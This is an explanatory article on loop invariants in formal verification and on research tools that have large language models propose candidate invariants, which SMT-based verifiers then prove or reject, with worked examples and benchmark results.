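# Loop Invariants from Large Language Models: How They Are Generated and Checked, and How Far They Can Be Trusted

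## What a loop invariant is and why it is hard to find

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true before a loop starts and still true after every pass through it. Invariants are central to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible run. People have mostly written invariants by hand, though computer scientists have built tools to find them automatically since the 1970s, with partial success. In the last few years, several research groups have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find them. The model proposes an invariant, and a separate program, the verifier, accepts or rejects it. How far the result can be trusted depends on which errors the verifier catches.

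### Why testing falls short

Most programmers check a program by running it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare described this habit in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A programmer tries particular cases and, after a reasonably wide variety of them has worked, believes that the program will always work. Hoare warned that for some programs, a mistaken belief could lead to "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war".

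Loops are where the habit is weakest, because the number of passes often depends on the input. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a small program as their running example. It keeps a number `a` and moves it up or down by 1 on each pass. The variable `j` counts the passes from 1, and `m` is a positive whole number that fixes how many there are. With a `while` loop in place of their `for` loop, it looks like this:

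```
a = 0;
j = 1;
while (j <= m) {
    if (unknown()) a = a + 1;
    else           a = a - 1;
    j = j + 1;
}
```

The function `unknown()` stands for anything outside the program's control, such as a user's choice. The task is to prove that `-m <= a <= m` when the loop ends.

For `m = 3` there are 8 possible sequences of ups and downs, and a tester could run them all. For `m = 30` there are more than a billion, and a user can always choose a larger `m`. Any test suite stops at some value of `m`, so larger values remain untested.

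An invariant replaces all these runs with one argument. If a statement is true before the loop starts, and every pass that begins with it true also ends with it true, then it is true after any number of passes. This is mathematical induction on the number of passes.

### The Hoare rule

Verification researchers write the goal as a Hoare triple, `{P} while B do S {Q}`. Here `P` is the precondition, `B` is the guard that the program tests before each pass, `S` is the loop body and `Q` is the postcondition. The triple means that if `P` holds at the start and the loop ends, then `Q` holds at the end. The rule for proving it needs one extra ingredient, the invariant `I`:

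```
P implies I      {I and B} S {I}      (I and not B) implies Q
-------------------------------------------------------------
                   {P} while B do S {Q}
```

Whoever proves the three statements above the line may conclude the one below it. Each has a name:

- **Establishment**: the precondition implies the invariant, so the invariant is true at the start.
- **Preservation**: if the invariant and the guard are both true and the body runs once, the invariant is true again.
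- **Sufficiency**: when the guard has become false, the invariant implies the postcondition.

Hoare's original rule for loops contained only the preservation step, and separate rules of consequence supplied the other two. Modern statements of the rule combine all three.

The rule does not show that the loop ends. Proving that requires a second argument, usually that some quantity decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. In the example, `m + 1 - j` works because it starts at `m` and decreases by 1 on each pass.

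### A worked example

In the example, `P` is `a = 0`, `j = 1` and `m > 0`, the guard `B` is `j <= m`, and `Q` is `-m <= a <= m`. Tracing the loop for `m = 3` suggests what the invariant should be.

| Moment | `j` | Possible values of `a` | `j - 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | -1, 1 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 3 | -2, 0, 2 | 2 |
| After pass 3 | 4 | -3, -1, 1, 3 | 3 |

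In every row `a` lies between `-(j-1)` and `j-1`. When `j` reaches 4 the guard `j <= 3` fails and the loop stops. The invariant that Li and colleagues give is

`-(j-1) <= a <= j-1` and `1 <= j <= m+1`.

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012), a survey of the invariants of standard algorithms, explains that an invariant is typically a weakened form of the postcondition, which turns back into the postcondition when the exit condition holds. Here the postcondition bounds `a` by `m`, the total number of passes, while the invariant bounds it by `j-1`, the number of passes so far. The survey calls the clause about `a` essential and the clause about `j` a bounding clause, because it only keeps `j` in range.

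*Establishment.* With `a = 0` and `j = 1`, the clause about `a` becomes `0 <= 0 <= 0`, which is true. The clause about `j` becomes `1 <= 1 <= m+1`, which is true because `m` is positive.

To check *preservation*, suppose the invariant and the guard `j <= m` hold and the body runs once. The counter becomes `j+1`, so the invariant now requires `a` to lie between `-j` and `j`. The old `a` was at most `j-1`, so after a step up it is at most `j`. It was at least `-(j-1)`, so after a step down it is at least `-j`. The new counter `j+1` is still at least 1, and it is at most `m+1` because `j <= m`.

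*Sufficiency.* The loop ends when `j <= m` is false, so `j > m`. The invariant also gives `j <= m+1`, and since `j` is a whole number, `j = m+1`. Substituting this into `-(j-1) <= a <= j-1` gives `-m <= a <= m`.

The bounding clause, `j <= m+1`, is necessary. Without it, the exit condition would permit `j = m+5`, and the bound on `a` would then be `m+4`, which proves nothing useful. ChatGPT-4o left out this clause when Li and colleagues first gave it the program.

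All of this treats the variables as whole numbers of unlimited size. Hoare pointed out that a proof holds only for machines whose arithmetic obeys the axioms the proof uses.

### True, inductive and useful

The postcondition itself, `-m <= a <= m`, is true before the loop and after every pass, but it fails as an invariant because it isn't preserved. Preservation must hold from every state that satisfies the candidate and the guard, including states the program can never reach. The state `m = 3`, `a = 3`, `j = 1` satisfies both, and one upward step from it leads to `a = 4`. No real run has `a = 3` before the first pass, but the candidate doesn't exclude it.

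An invariant is inductive if its preservation follows from the invariant and the guard alone. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, stress that this lets a tool check preservation by examining only the loop body. However, many true statements about a loop are not inductive on their own.

Some of them qualify when combined with other conditions. For example, `-m <= a <= m` holds up when added to the correct invariant above, because a pass under the guard `j <= m` leaves `a` between `-j` and `j`, and therefore between `-m` and `m`. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this relative inductiveness in *LimICE*. They treat a complete invariant as an ordered sequence of lemmas, where later lemmas may depend on earlier ones, and their tool builds it one lemma at a time.

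An invariant is correct if it satisfies establishment and preservation, but it is useful for the proof only if it also satisfies sufficiency. *Can ChatGPT support software verification?* (Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim, 2023) gives the example of a loop that starts with `x = n` and `y = 0`, then subtracts 1 from `x` and adds 1 to `y` until `x` is no longer positive. The goal is to prove that `y == n` at the end. The invariant `x+y == n` proves this because `x` is 0 when the loop ends. The statements `x <= n` and `y >= 0` are also correct invariants, but they allow `y` to be any non-negative value.

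The invariant this loop needs depends on the type of its variables. Jansen and colleagues declare them as unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. Kamath and colleagues use ordinary integers, so their invariant needs the extra clause `x >= 0`. Without that clause, the exit condition gives only `x <= 0`, and `y` might exceed `n`.

### What the machine checks

Verifiers automate this arithmetic, which would be tedious to do by hand for a real program. A verifier such as Frama-C takes annotated C code and generates verification conditions, which are logical formulas. Each formula, if true, establishes one step of the proof, for example that a particular clause of the invariant still holds after a pass through the loop.

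The verifier passes each formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data. To prove a condition, the solver searches for values that make it false. If none exist, the condition holds. Any values it finds are a counterexample, like `m = 3`, `a = 3`, `j = 1` above. For formulas that only add and compare whole numbers, a known algorithm can always determine whether such values exist, given enough time.

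### Why no algorithm always succeeds

*Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, by Blass and Gurevich, points out that in one sense every correct loop has an invariant, because the set of all states the loop can reach is always one. The difficulty is describing that set in a form that anyone can check, and Blass and Gurevich proved in 2001 that this is sometimes impossible. Their program has one loop and three variables, and its only arithmetic is adding one, doubling, and halving with rounding down. It runs forever when all three variables start at 0, but every invariant that proves this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every possible state, whether the invariant holds there.

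An invariant for this program must include every state the loop can reach from the start and exclude every state from which the loop would eventually exit. Blass and Gurevich constructed the program so that no algorithm can separate those two sets.

Even if we look only for simple invariants, we cannot always decide by algorithm whether a suitable one exists. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, study the problem of deciding whether a given class of invariants contains an inductive invariant that proves a given property of a program. They found that no algorithm can do this for invariants that are unions of polyhedra, even when the program's updates are linear and its steps have no conditions. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, such as the four in the worked example. For simple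 linear loops, however, the problem is decidable.

The remaining case was a single polyhedron at each point of the program, for programs with only linear arithmetic. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) settled it in September 2026, again with a negative answer, which holds even for programs with six numerical variables. The proof converts any two-counter machine, a very simple model of a computer, into a program that has a suitable polyhedral invariant exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an invariant exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

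The same paper notes, more encouragingly, that a computer can list every polyhedral candidate and test each one, because the test is decidable. This search eventually finds a suitable invariant if one exists and otherwise never stops. Nobody would run it in practice, but it shows that the hard part is finding a suitable candidate. Testing one is routine, so anything that produces good candidates early is valuable, even if it often produces bad ones. Researchers call it guess-and-check when one component proposes candidates and another tests them.

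### Earlier ways of searching

The oldest automatic methods analyse the program text symbolically. Abstract interpretation executes the program on descriptions of many values at once, such as intervals. In the worked example, the interval for `a` keeps growing, from [0, 0] to [-1, 1] to [-2, 2] and so on. Tools therefore apply a widening operator, which typically sets such bounds to infinity. This leaves only the fact that `a` is some whole number, which is true but useless. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of two variables, can express the right invariant, but Monniaux notes that widening is a heuristic and may miss a suitable invariant even when the class contains one. Template methods fix the shape of the invariant and solve for its coefficients, so they cannot find an invariant of another shape. *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* (Colón, Sankaranarayanan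 and Sipma, 2003) introduced the linear version, and *Proving Unsatisfiability in Non-linear Arithmetic by Duality* (Larraz, Oliveras and colleagues) sets out its steps. The method starts with an inequality with unknown coefficients, say `c1*a + c2*j + c3*m >= d`, and requires that it hold when the loop is first reached and that each iteration preserve it. Farkas' Lemma, a theorem about when some linear inequalities imply another, then turns this requirement into equations and inequalities on the unknowns alone. One solution is `-a + j >= 1`, the upper bound on `a` from the worked example.

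*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presented Daikon, a tool that guesses invariants from program runs. Daikon starts from a fixed list of possible properties, such as "x is constant", "x is at most y" or "z is a linear function of x and y", and tries each on every suitable combination of variables. It drops a property at the first recorded state that violates it and reports those that survive enough tests. Ernst and colleagues ran a textbook array-summing program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon recovered the textbook's invariants and a crucial one the textbook had omitted, that the variable `N` equals the length of the array. It also reported that `N` lies between 7 and 13, which reflected the test arrays rather than the program and disappeared when the test arrays changed. Furia and colleagues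 call the method an "educated guess" and say it relates to static analysis as testing relates to proof.

The ICE scheme learns from failed candidates, using a teacher and a learner. The teacher is a verifier that checks each candidate and returns a counterexample if it fails. The learner, which has no access to the program, then proposes a new candidate that fits all the counterexamples so far. If a candidate fails establishment, the teacher returns a positive counterexample, a state that the invariant must include, such as `a = 0`, `j = 1`, `m = 3`. If it fails sufficiency, the teacher returns a negative counterexample, a state that the invariant must exclude, such as `a = 4`, `j = 5`, `m = 3`, where the loop has ended and the postcondition is false.

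*Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, by Garg, Neider and colleagues, explains why preservation needs a different kind of counterexample. When a candidate fails to survive a pass through the loop, the verifier has a state inside the candidate and a successor outside it. It cannot determine whether the invariant should include both states or exclude the first, because the correct invariant is not yet known. It therefore returns the pair, and any candidate containing the first state must also contain the second. The step from `a = 3`, `j = 1` to `a = 4`, `j = 2` with `m = 3` is such a pair, and the correct invariant meets this condition by excluding the first state. Garg and colleagues used decision trees as the learner and found invariants for all of the roughly 50 programs they tried. On harder problems, according to Fan and colleagues, the counterexamples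 can accumulate until they over-constrain the search and it fails.

### What a language model adds

A language model proposes a candidate by reading the source code. It can use the loop body, the variable names and the final assertion together, and it can write a formula of any shape without a template or recorded runs. In the worked example, it can directly propose the relation between `a` and `j`, which interval analysis cannot express and an ICE learner would have to infer from individual states. Nothing guarantees that the candidate is correct. Fan and colleagues report that models often struggle to produce a completely correct invariant directly, and a missing bound such as `j <= m+1` is enough to make a proof fail. Kamath and colleagues therefore leave the decision entirely to the verifier, which rejects wrong candidates. If all three conditions pass, the Hoare triple holds regardless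 of where the invariant came from.

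## Asking a language model for candidate invariants

Anyone who builds a tool around a language model has to decide what to show the model, what to ask for, where in the program the invariant may go, how many answers to request, and which model to use.

### What to show the model

The simplest prompt contains the original C program. Jansen and colleagues added one line above the loop, `//@ loop invariant [mask];`, and told ChatGPT to fill in `[mask]`. The line is in ACSL, the annotation language that Frama-C reads, so the answer can go straight to the verifier. For a loop that counts `x` down from `n` while `y` counts up, ChatGPT filled in `x+y==n`.

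A verifier can reject a true invariant because of how it is written. In one example, a loop adds 1 to `x` and doubles `y` on each pass, and ChatGPT proposed `x <= 6 && y == pow(2, x)`. This is true, but Frama-C rejected it because `pow` uses floating-point numbers.

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, gave the model each problem as logical formulas for the precondition, the effect of one pass through the loop, and the postcondition, with no C code. An exclamation mark indicates a variable's new value, so the C statement `x = x + 1` becomes `(= x! (+ x 1))`. Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, had chosen this format so that their results would not depend on one particular translation of C into logic.

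Small models do badly with it. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, mostly described the problem in English, and Akhond and colleagues dropped it from their study. The notation is probably part of the reason. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave C source code to the same model and asked for a C condition, and it produced a verified invariant for 342 of 866 programs.

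A prompt can also combine the formats. The prompt in *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Jha and colleagues, 2025) contained the C code, its control-flow graph, and the solver's file of formulas with a blank where the invariant belongs.

### What to ask for, and where to put it

Most of these prompts are short. The one Li and colleagues use asks for loop invariants, written as C assertions, that help prove the final assertion. It advises the model to consider both the case where the loop never runs and the moment when it ends, and to repeat any precondition that stays true throughout. The model may join conditions with "and" or "or" and must not explain itself. For the worked example with `a`, `j` and `m`, ChatGPT-4o's answer in Frama-C's notation was:

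```
loop invariant a >= -(j - 1) && a <= (j - 1);
loop invariant j >= 1;
loop invariant m > 0;
```

The first line is the important relation, and the last repeats the precondition. The bound `j <= m+1` is missing. Li and colleagues find this typical. Models' answers tend to be roughly right but wrong in the details, and off-by-one errors are very common.

Another common answer is the assertion itself, which gives the verifier no new information. Jansen and colleagues found that ChatGPT copied a nearby assertion in 30 of 106 programs, and Frama-C confirmed 23 of the copies as correct invariants. Newer models still do this. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which their best models' invariants had led to a timeout, and found that 19 of the invariants were identical to the assertion and 4 more were nearly identical.

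Tools differ in how much they request at once. Wei and colleagues ask for exactly one condition and Li and colleagues for a set of assertions, while the tool Clause2Inv asks only for simple clauses and assembles them into an invariant itself. Asking for clauses suits weak models. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.6% for Clause2Inv and 81.9% for their own tool, though theirs solved more programs at least once in five runs (431 against 408). They conclude that simple clauses miss the complex invariants that harder programs need. Their tool also sends the model detailed feedback after a failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the prompt requests.

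The model must also say where the invariant goes, which matters when a program has several loops. Wei and colleagues number the lines, list the start of each loop body as a possible point, and require an answer of the form `After line X, insert assume(condition);`. The model must give one point and one condition for the whole program. A filter discards any condition that would change a variable, such as one containing `++`. When they let GPT-5.2 choose from a wider set of points, including points before a loop, it solved 697 programs instead of 710, a small difference that gives no sign that the wider choice helped.

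### Instructions, examples and failures

Akhond and colleagues tested the prompt itself. They used GPT-4o and Mistral-large, in versions from May and July 2024, on 210 problems. They drew 50 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the SMT solver Z3 accepted any of them. The problems were a random sample from 429 for which Chakraborty and colleagues already had at least one working invariant, so the success rates would probably be lower on an unselected set.

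| Prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40% | 21% |
| Problem and instructions | 49% | 31% |
| Problem and solved examples | 76% | 73% |
| Problem and failed attempts | 34% | 23% |
| Problem and examples of both kinds | 71% | 68% |

The instructions were to note the conditions of the problem, find a statement that is true before, during and after the loop, and avoid undeclared variables. They helped both models somewhat. Solved examples helped far more and reduced the number of answers needed. With examples, GPT-4o solved 61% of the problems within ten answers, compared with 19% when given only the problem.

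The choice of examples also matters. Akhond and colleagues searched the same benchmark for two similar problems, either by comparing meaning with a language model or by comparing the structure of the formulas. Comparing structure worked better, with 61% against 43% at ten answers, though the gap shrank to 76% against 72% at fifty.

Some of this gain may come from copying the examples. In one pair that the paper prints, both loops start with `x = 1` and `y = 0`, and on each pass they set `x` to 0 and add 1 to `y`, as long as `y` is below 1024. The example requires `x = 0` at the end, while the new problem requires only that `x` is not 1. Any invariant that proves the example also proves the new problem, so a model can succeed by repeating it. A programmer with unusual code would have no example this similar to supply.

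GPT-4o scored 78%, the highest figure in the study, when prompts combined instructions with solved examples. But that figure excludes the 53% of combined prompts that failed because they exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 37%. The result therefore doesn't show that the combination works better than examples alone.

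GPT-4o did worse when shown failed attempts than when shown no examples. It was told that the verifier had found a counterexample to each one, but it sometimes imitated them anyway. For a problem whose correct invariant was `1 <= x <= 101`, GPT-4o was shown the failed candidate `x <= 11 and y = 10 - x` from another problem and answered `x <= 101 and y > 101 - x`, which has much the same form. Mixing failures with solved examples also lowered the score, to 71% according to the paper's table and 61% according to its text.

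Dividing the problem into parts was the least effective approach. Akhond and colleagues asked separately for statements satisfying establishment, preservation and sufficiency, and collected ten answers for each. They then showed the model all thirty answers with the solver's verdicts and asked it to combine them. GPT-4o satisfied establishment on 45% of the problems, sufficiency on 40% and preservation on only 15%. The combined prompt solved at most 8%.

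Combining candidates can fail because a single statement must meet all three conditions, and each condition is easy to meet with a statement that is useless for the others. For example, "true" satisfies establishment for any loop, and the postcondition satisfies sufficiency, but joining them yields only the postcondition, which often isn't preserved. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Akhond and colleagues put a correct invariant among the candidates in an informal test on ten problems, none of the 50 combined answers matched it.

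### Do newer models need the same help?

GPT-4o and Mistral-large are now old models. Wei and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on the much newer GPT-5.2, using one answer for each of 866 longer C programs.

| Prompt for GPT-5.2 | Verified invariants |
|---|---|
| Program only | 710 |
| Two examples | 764 |
| Four examples | 756 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 639 |

Examples still help, but the unaided model already succeeds on 82% of the programs, so there is less to gain. Step-by-step reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, led to 71 fewer verified invariants, which is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the extra steps don't improve the invariants enough to justify the time they take, but this explains slower runs better than it explains the drop in verified invariants.

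More elaborate prompting has not helped much either. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) presents VerIbmc, a tool that can prompt a model with worked examples in any of four styles. In one style the examples prove each invariant by induction, and in another they derive it from the Hoare rule. A "tree-of-thought" version tries all four, scores each by how many of the resulting clauses the verifier can prove, and spends the remaining calls on the best two. Across five models and two set-ups, this version solved fewer programs than the plain one in nine of ten comparisons. With Llama 3.1, the number solved fell from 342 to 285. The one gain, from 409 to 414, is small enough to be chance.

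The choice of model matters more than any of this. With the same prompt, the number of verified invariants on the 866 programs of Wei and colleagues ranged from 342 for Llama 3.1 to 710 for GPT-5.2. Pirzada and colleagues also found that using a stronger model improved their results more than any change of strategy.

It is less clear whether models trained to reason before answering have an advantage. Bharti and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on Code2Inv, a standard benchmark of 133 programs, and it solved all of them on its first proposal. The smaller o1-mini solved 128 and o3-mini 95. The programs are short and have been public since 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data. On Wei and colleagues' harder set, the later reasoning model o3 produced 550 verified invariants, well below GPT-5.2's total.

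### Drawing several answers

The same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Li and colleagues tested five models on 460 programs, with five runs per program. OpenAI's o4-mini found a working invariant on its first attempt in at least one run for 324 programs, the most of any model, but only 700 of its 2,300 runs succeeded on the first attempt. GPT-4.1 had first-attempt successes on fewer programs, 305, but in 1,259 runs.

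In 2023 the remedy was to sample many answers. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to ten minutes per problem, stopping at the first success. On the 250 problems it solved, the median number of candidates was 62. Each wrong candidate required a call to the solver, and in an interactive verifier such as Dafny it would have taken up a person's time.

They therefore trained a ranker to put promising candidates first. It represents the problem and each candidate as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to transform them so that a problem lies close to its correct invariants and far from wrong ones. The solver checks the closest candidate first.

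The ranker should be compared with a shuffled list, because sampling stopped at the first success and so the correct invariant always came last. Shuffling would put it at a median position of 31, while the trained ranker put it at 4. Embeddings without the training did no better than shuffling. For GPT-4, the trained ranker improved the position from about 5 to 2. Ranking cannot help when no candidate is correct, and it is less useful now that good models often succeed within a few attempts.

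Wei and colleagues check candidates in parallel. Their best-of-N sampling draws N answers from GPT-5.2 and keeps the one that gives the fastest proof. They compared this with UAutomizer, a verifier that also searches for its own invariants. One answer from GPT-5.2 enabled 21 proofs within 60 seconds that UAutomizer alone could not complete in that time, and eight answers enabled 25. More than eight brought no further benefit, because each candidate needs two verifier runs and the runs competed for memory and processors.

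### Training a model for the task

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, here programs paired with correct invariants. Such pairs are scarce, so Wei and colleagues made their own. GPT-4o wrote new C programs, UAutomizer proved them, and the invariants from its proofs became the training answers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, produced 419 verified invariants before fine-tuning on material from 3,589 programs and 431 after. Repeated runs confirmed that the gain was real but small.

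Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the training answers. One of their programs starts with `x = 0` and `y = 100`, then repeatedly adds 3 to `x` and subtracts 5 from `y` until `y` is 0 or less. The goal is to prove that `x > y` when the loop ends. UAutomizer's invariant is 603 characters long and lists 21 alternatives, such as "`x` is at least 45 and `y` at least 21". The equation `5*x + 3*y == 300` is also enough for the proof. Each pass adds 15 to `5*x` and subtracts 15 from `3*y`, so the sum stays at 300, and once `y` is 0 or less, `x` must be at least 60. A model trained on the long version learns UAutomizer's way of writing invariants but little about the loop.

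The method cleans up each raw invariant in two stages. A fixed set of rules removes clutter such as `n <= n`, and then a language model proposes up to four shorter versions of anything still longer than 20 characters. Since the rewriting may introduce errors, UAutomizer checks the results, and only invariants that are both correct and sufficient go into the training set, which has 7,284 examples.

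On 123 hard problems, the share of correct invariants from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B changed as follows:

| Training data | Correct invariants |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Raw UAutomizer output | 29.3% |
| After the fixed rules | 33.1% |
| After both stages | 44.4% |

On the easier problems, raw output even lowered the same model's share of correct invariants from 42.3% to 26.9%, while the fully cleaned data raised it to 50.8%.

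Pinto and colleagues also report that their 14-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5.2 on average verification time, at about 163 seconds per hard problem, although its correctness is 43.4%, compared with 72.4% for GPT-5.2. The times can be similar because UAutomizer also runs on the original program in parallel and only the faster run counts, so a wrong invariant doesn't add to the time. GPT-5.2 also takes longer to answer. Excluding the models' response times, it averages 155.6 seconds, compared with 162.1 for the smaller model.

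A different approach trains the model directly on the verifier's results. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its output passes a verifier for Dafny, Rust or Python. Most earlier systems used the verifier only after training.

### Running the model locally

Small models are of interest because many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so a company that uses one must send its source code to a third party. Pirzada and colleagues point out that some industrial users are not allowed to do this. Others object to the cost, or need to repeat a result later with the same model. VerIbmc therefore uses only models that the user can download and run.

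VerIbmc also avoids calling the model where it can. It first runs the verifier ESBMC on the program without any invariant, which settles the easy cases. Then it generates simple guesses mechanically, comparing every variable with every other variable and with every constant in the loop, using the six relations `<`, `<=`, `=`, `!=`, `>=` and `>`. With V variables and C constants, there are at most 6(V² + VC) guesses. ESBMC tests each one separately for establishment and preservation, and VerIbmc combines those that pass both tests and tries to prove the program with them.

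Pirzada and colleagues illustrate this with a small program:

```
x = 1;
y = unknown();
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x = x + 1; }
```

The goal is to prove `y < 10` at the end. Two variables and the constants 0, 1 and 10 give at most 60 guesses, and the useful ones that hold are `x >= 1` and `x >= 0`. No guess that restricts `y` alone can hold, because `y` may have any value at the start. The two useful guesses don't prove the goal, so VerIbmc passes them to the language model as established facts. The proof still needs a relation between the variables, `x == 1 || y + x == 11`, which no comparison of two single values can express. In this example the model supplies it, along with a false clause that VerIbmc discards.

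Of 499 programs, ESBMC settled 114 with no invariant, and the mechanical guesses solved another 75 without a call to a model. A further 248 were solved only with a model, and no combination of model and strategy solved the remaining 62.

The weakest models benefit most from the symbolic work. Llama 3.1 solved 307 programs without it and 342 with it, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the largest tested, solved 428 without it and 431 with it. The higher figures are the best of three runs, and two of the three runs with GPT-OSS-120B also ended at 428, so its gain may be due to chance. Llama 3.1's gain is too large to be explained that way. But the mechanical guesses alone don't account for it, because the version without them also lacks the step that salvages good clauses from a failed answer.

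## Checking a candidate with a verifier

The tools built around language models rely on a candidate only after a verifier has proved it. They differ in how they divide that proof and in what they can conclude when part of it fails.

Wei and colleagues illustrate their tool, Quokka, with a variable that starts at 3 and grows by 7 on each pass. A simple version looks like this:

```
x = 3;
while (unknown()) {
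    x = x + 7;
}
assert(x != 700);
```

The loop may stop after any number of passes, and the goal is to prove that `x` is not 700 when it stops. This is true because `x` always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, while 700 leaves remainder 0. Suppose a model proposes three candidates: `x > 0`, `x % 7 == 3` and `x % 7 == 2`, where `%` gives the remainder. For now, we assume `x` is a whole number of unlimited size.

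### The direct check

The simplest check negates each of the three conditions and asks an SMT solver for values that satisfy the negation. For a candidate `I` and this loop, with `x'` for the value after one more pass, the negated conditions are:

- **Establishment**: `x = 3`, and `I` is false for `x`.
- **Preservation**: `I` is true for `x`, `x' = x + 7`, and `I` is false for `x'`.
- **Sufficiency**: `I` is true for `x`, and `x = 700`.

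The guard doesn't appear because `unknown()` puts no restriction on `x`.

The solver returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". The good answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that the original condition holds. "Satisfiable" comes with a counterexample.

| Candidate | Establishment | Preservation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > 0` | holds | holds | fails at `x = 700` |
| `x % 7 == 3` | holds | holds | holds |
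| `x % 7 == 2` | fails at `x = 3` | holds | holds |

The candidate `x > 0` is true but too weak to rule out the counterexample `x = 700`. The loop never reaches that value, so the counterexample doesn't show a bug in the program.

The false candidate, `x % 7 == 2`, passes two of the three tests. Preservation holds because adding 7 to `x` doesn't change its remainder when divided by 7, and sufficiency holds because 700 doesn't leave remainder 2. The candidate fails establishment because it is false before the first iteration.

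### Assuming the candidate and proving it

The direct check requires the candidate to carry the whole proof. But a verifier such as UAutomizer can find some invariants by itself, and a candidate might be useful just by giving it a start. Quokka takes a candidate `q` and a location in the program, and runs two queries in parallel:

- The **candidate query** inserts `assert(q)` at the location and checks whether `q` is true every time a run gets there.
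- The **target query** inserts `assume(q)` at the same location and checks whether the target holds in the modified program.

When `q` is false, a failed assertion is an error, while a failed assumption ends the run at that point without one. The verifier ignores anything the run would have done afterwards.

Each query returns proved, refuted or unknown, and three rules combine the answers:

- If the target query returns refuted, the result is refuted, whatever the candidate query returns.
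- If the candidate query returns proved and the target query returns proved or unknown, the result is the target query's answer.
- If the candidate query doesn't return proved and the target query doesn't return refuted, the result is unknown.

Of the nine possible combinations, only one gives a proof: both queries must return proved.

Next, we place the candidates at the start of the loop body. With `x % 7 == 3`, the candidate query is easy because `x` is 3 on the first pass and adding 7 preserves the remainder. The target query is also easy because either the loop never ran and `x` is 3, or the last pass began with remainder 3 and added 7. Neither case gives 700, which the verifier establishes by examining only one pass, so the result is proved.

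With `x > 0`, the candidate query succeeds, but the candidate barely helps with the target query because `x` might have been 693 at the start of the last pass. The verifier must find the rest of the proof itself, as it would without a candidate. If it does, the proof is valid, but if it runs out of time, the result is unknown.

With `x % 7 == 2`, the target query runs on this program:

```
x = 3;
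while (unknown()) {
    assume(x % 7 == 2);
    x = x + 7;
}
assert(x != 700);
```

Any run that enters the loop stops at the assumption, because `x` is 3. The only run that reaches the end skips the loop and finishes with `x = 3`. The verifier therefore correctly returns proved, but for a program that does almost nothing. The candidate query returns refuted, so the proof is disregarded and the combined result is unknown.

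### Why the rules are sound

Wei and colleagues prove that if these rules return proved, the target is true of the original program, and if they return refuted, the target is false. The theorem requires the verifier to be right whenever it returns proved or refuted, but the verifier may return unknown at any time.

Suppose the result is *proved*.

1. Both queries must have returned proved, since no other combination gives this result.
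2. The verifier is sound, so `q` is true at its location in every run of the original program, and the target holds in every run of the modified program.
3. Take any run of the original program. Whenever it reaches the location, `q` is true, so the assumption never stops it. The modified program therefore has the same run.
4. The target holds in that run. This argument works for every run, so the target holds in the original program.

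Suppose the result is *refuted*.

1. The target query must have returned refuted, so some run of the modified program violates the target.
2. The assumption didn't stop that run before the violation, and an assumption has no other effect.
3. The original program can therefore make the same run, and the target is false.

A refutation is valid whether or not `q` is true. For example, if the target is changed to `x != 710`, it is false because 101 passes take `x` from 3 to 710. The candidate `x < 1000` is also false, since `x` can grow without limit. A verifier that assumes this candidate can still find the real error, because `x` stays below 1000 throughout the 101 passes.

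Verifying the target under the assumption is not enough to prove it, because the assumption may have removed exactly the runs that violate the target. In the extreme case, assuming the candidate `false` stops every run that reaches it, so anything after it becomes provable. Quokka therefore needs the candidate query as well. For the same reason, it would be dangerous to let a model add its own assumption statements outside this scheme.

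Step 3 of the proof also depends on the candidate not changing any variables. In C, `assume(x = 3)` with a single equals sign would set `x` to 3, and the modified program would no longer have the same runs as the original. Quokka's filter against such conditions is therefore needed for soundness as well as for checking syntax.

*LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling* (Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses invariants to remove the loop. The theorem prover Vampire tries to prove each candidate, and the tool discards those Vampire can't prove. It then replaces the loop with an assumption that the proved invariants hold and the guard is false.

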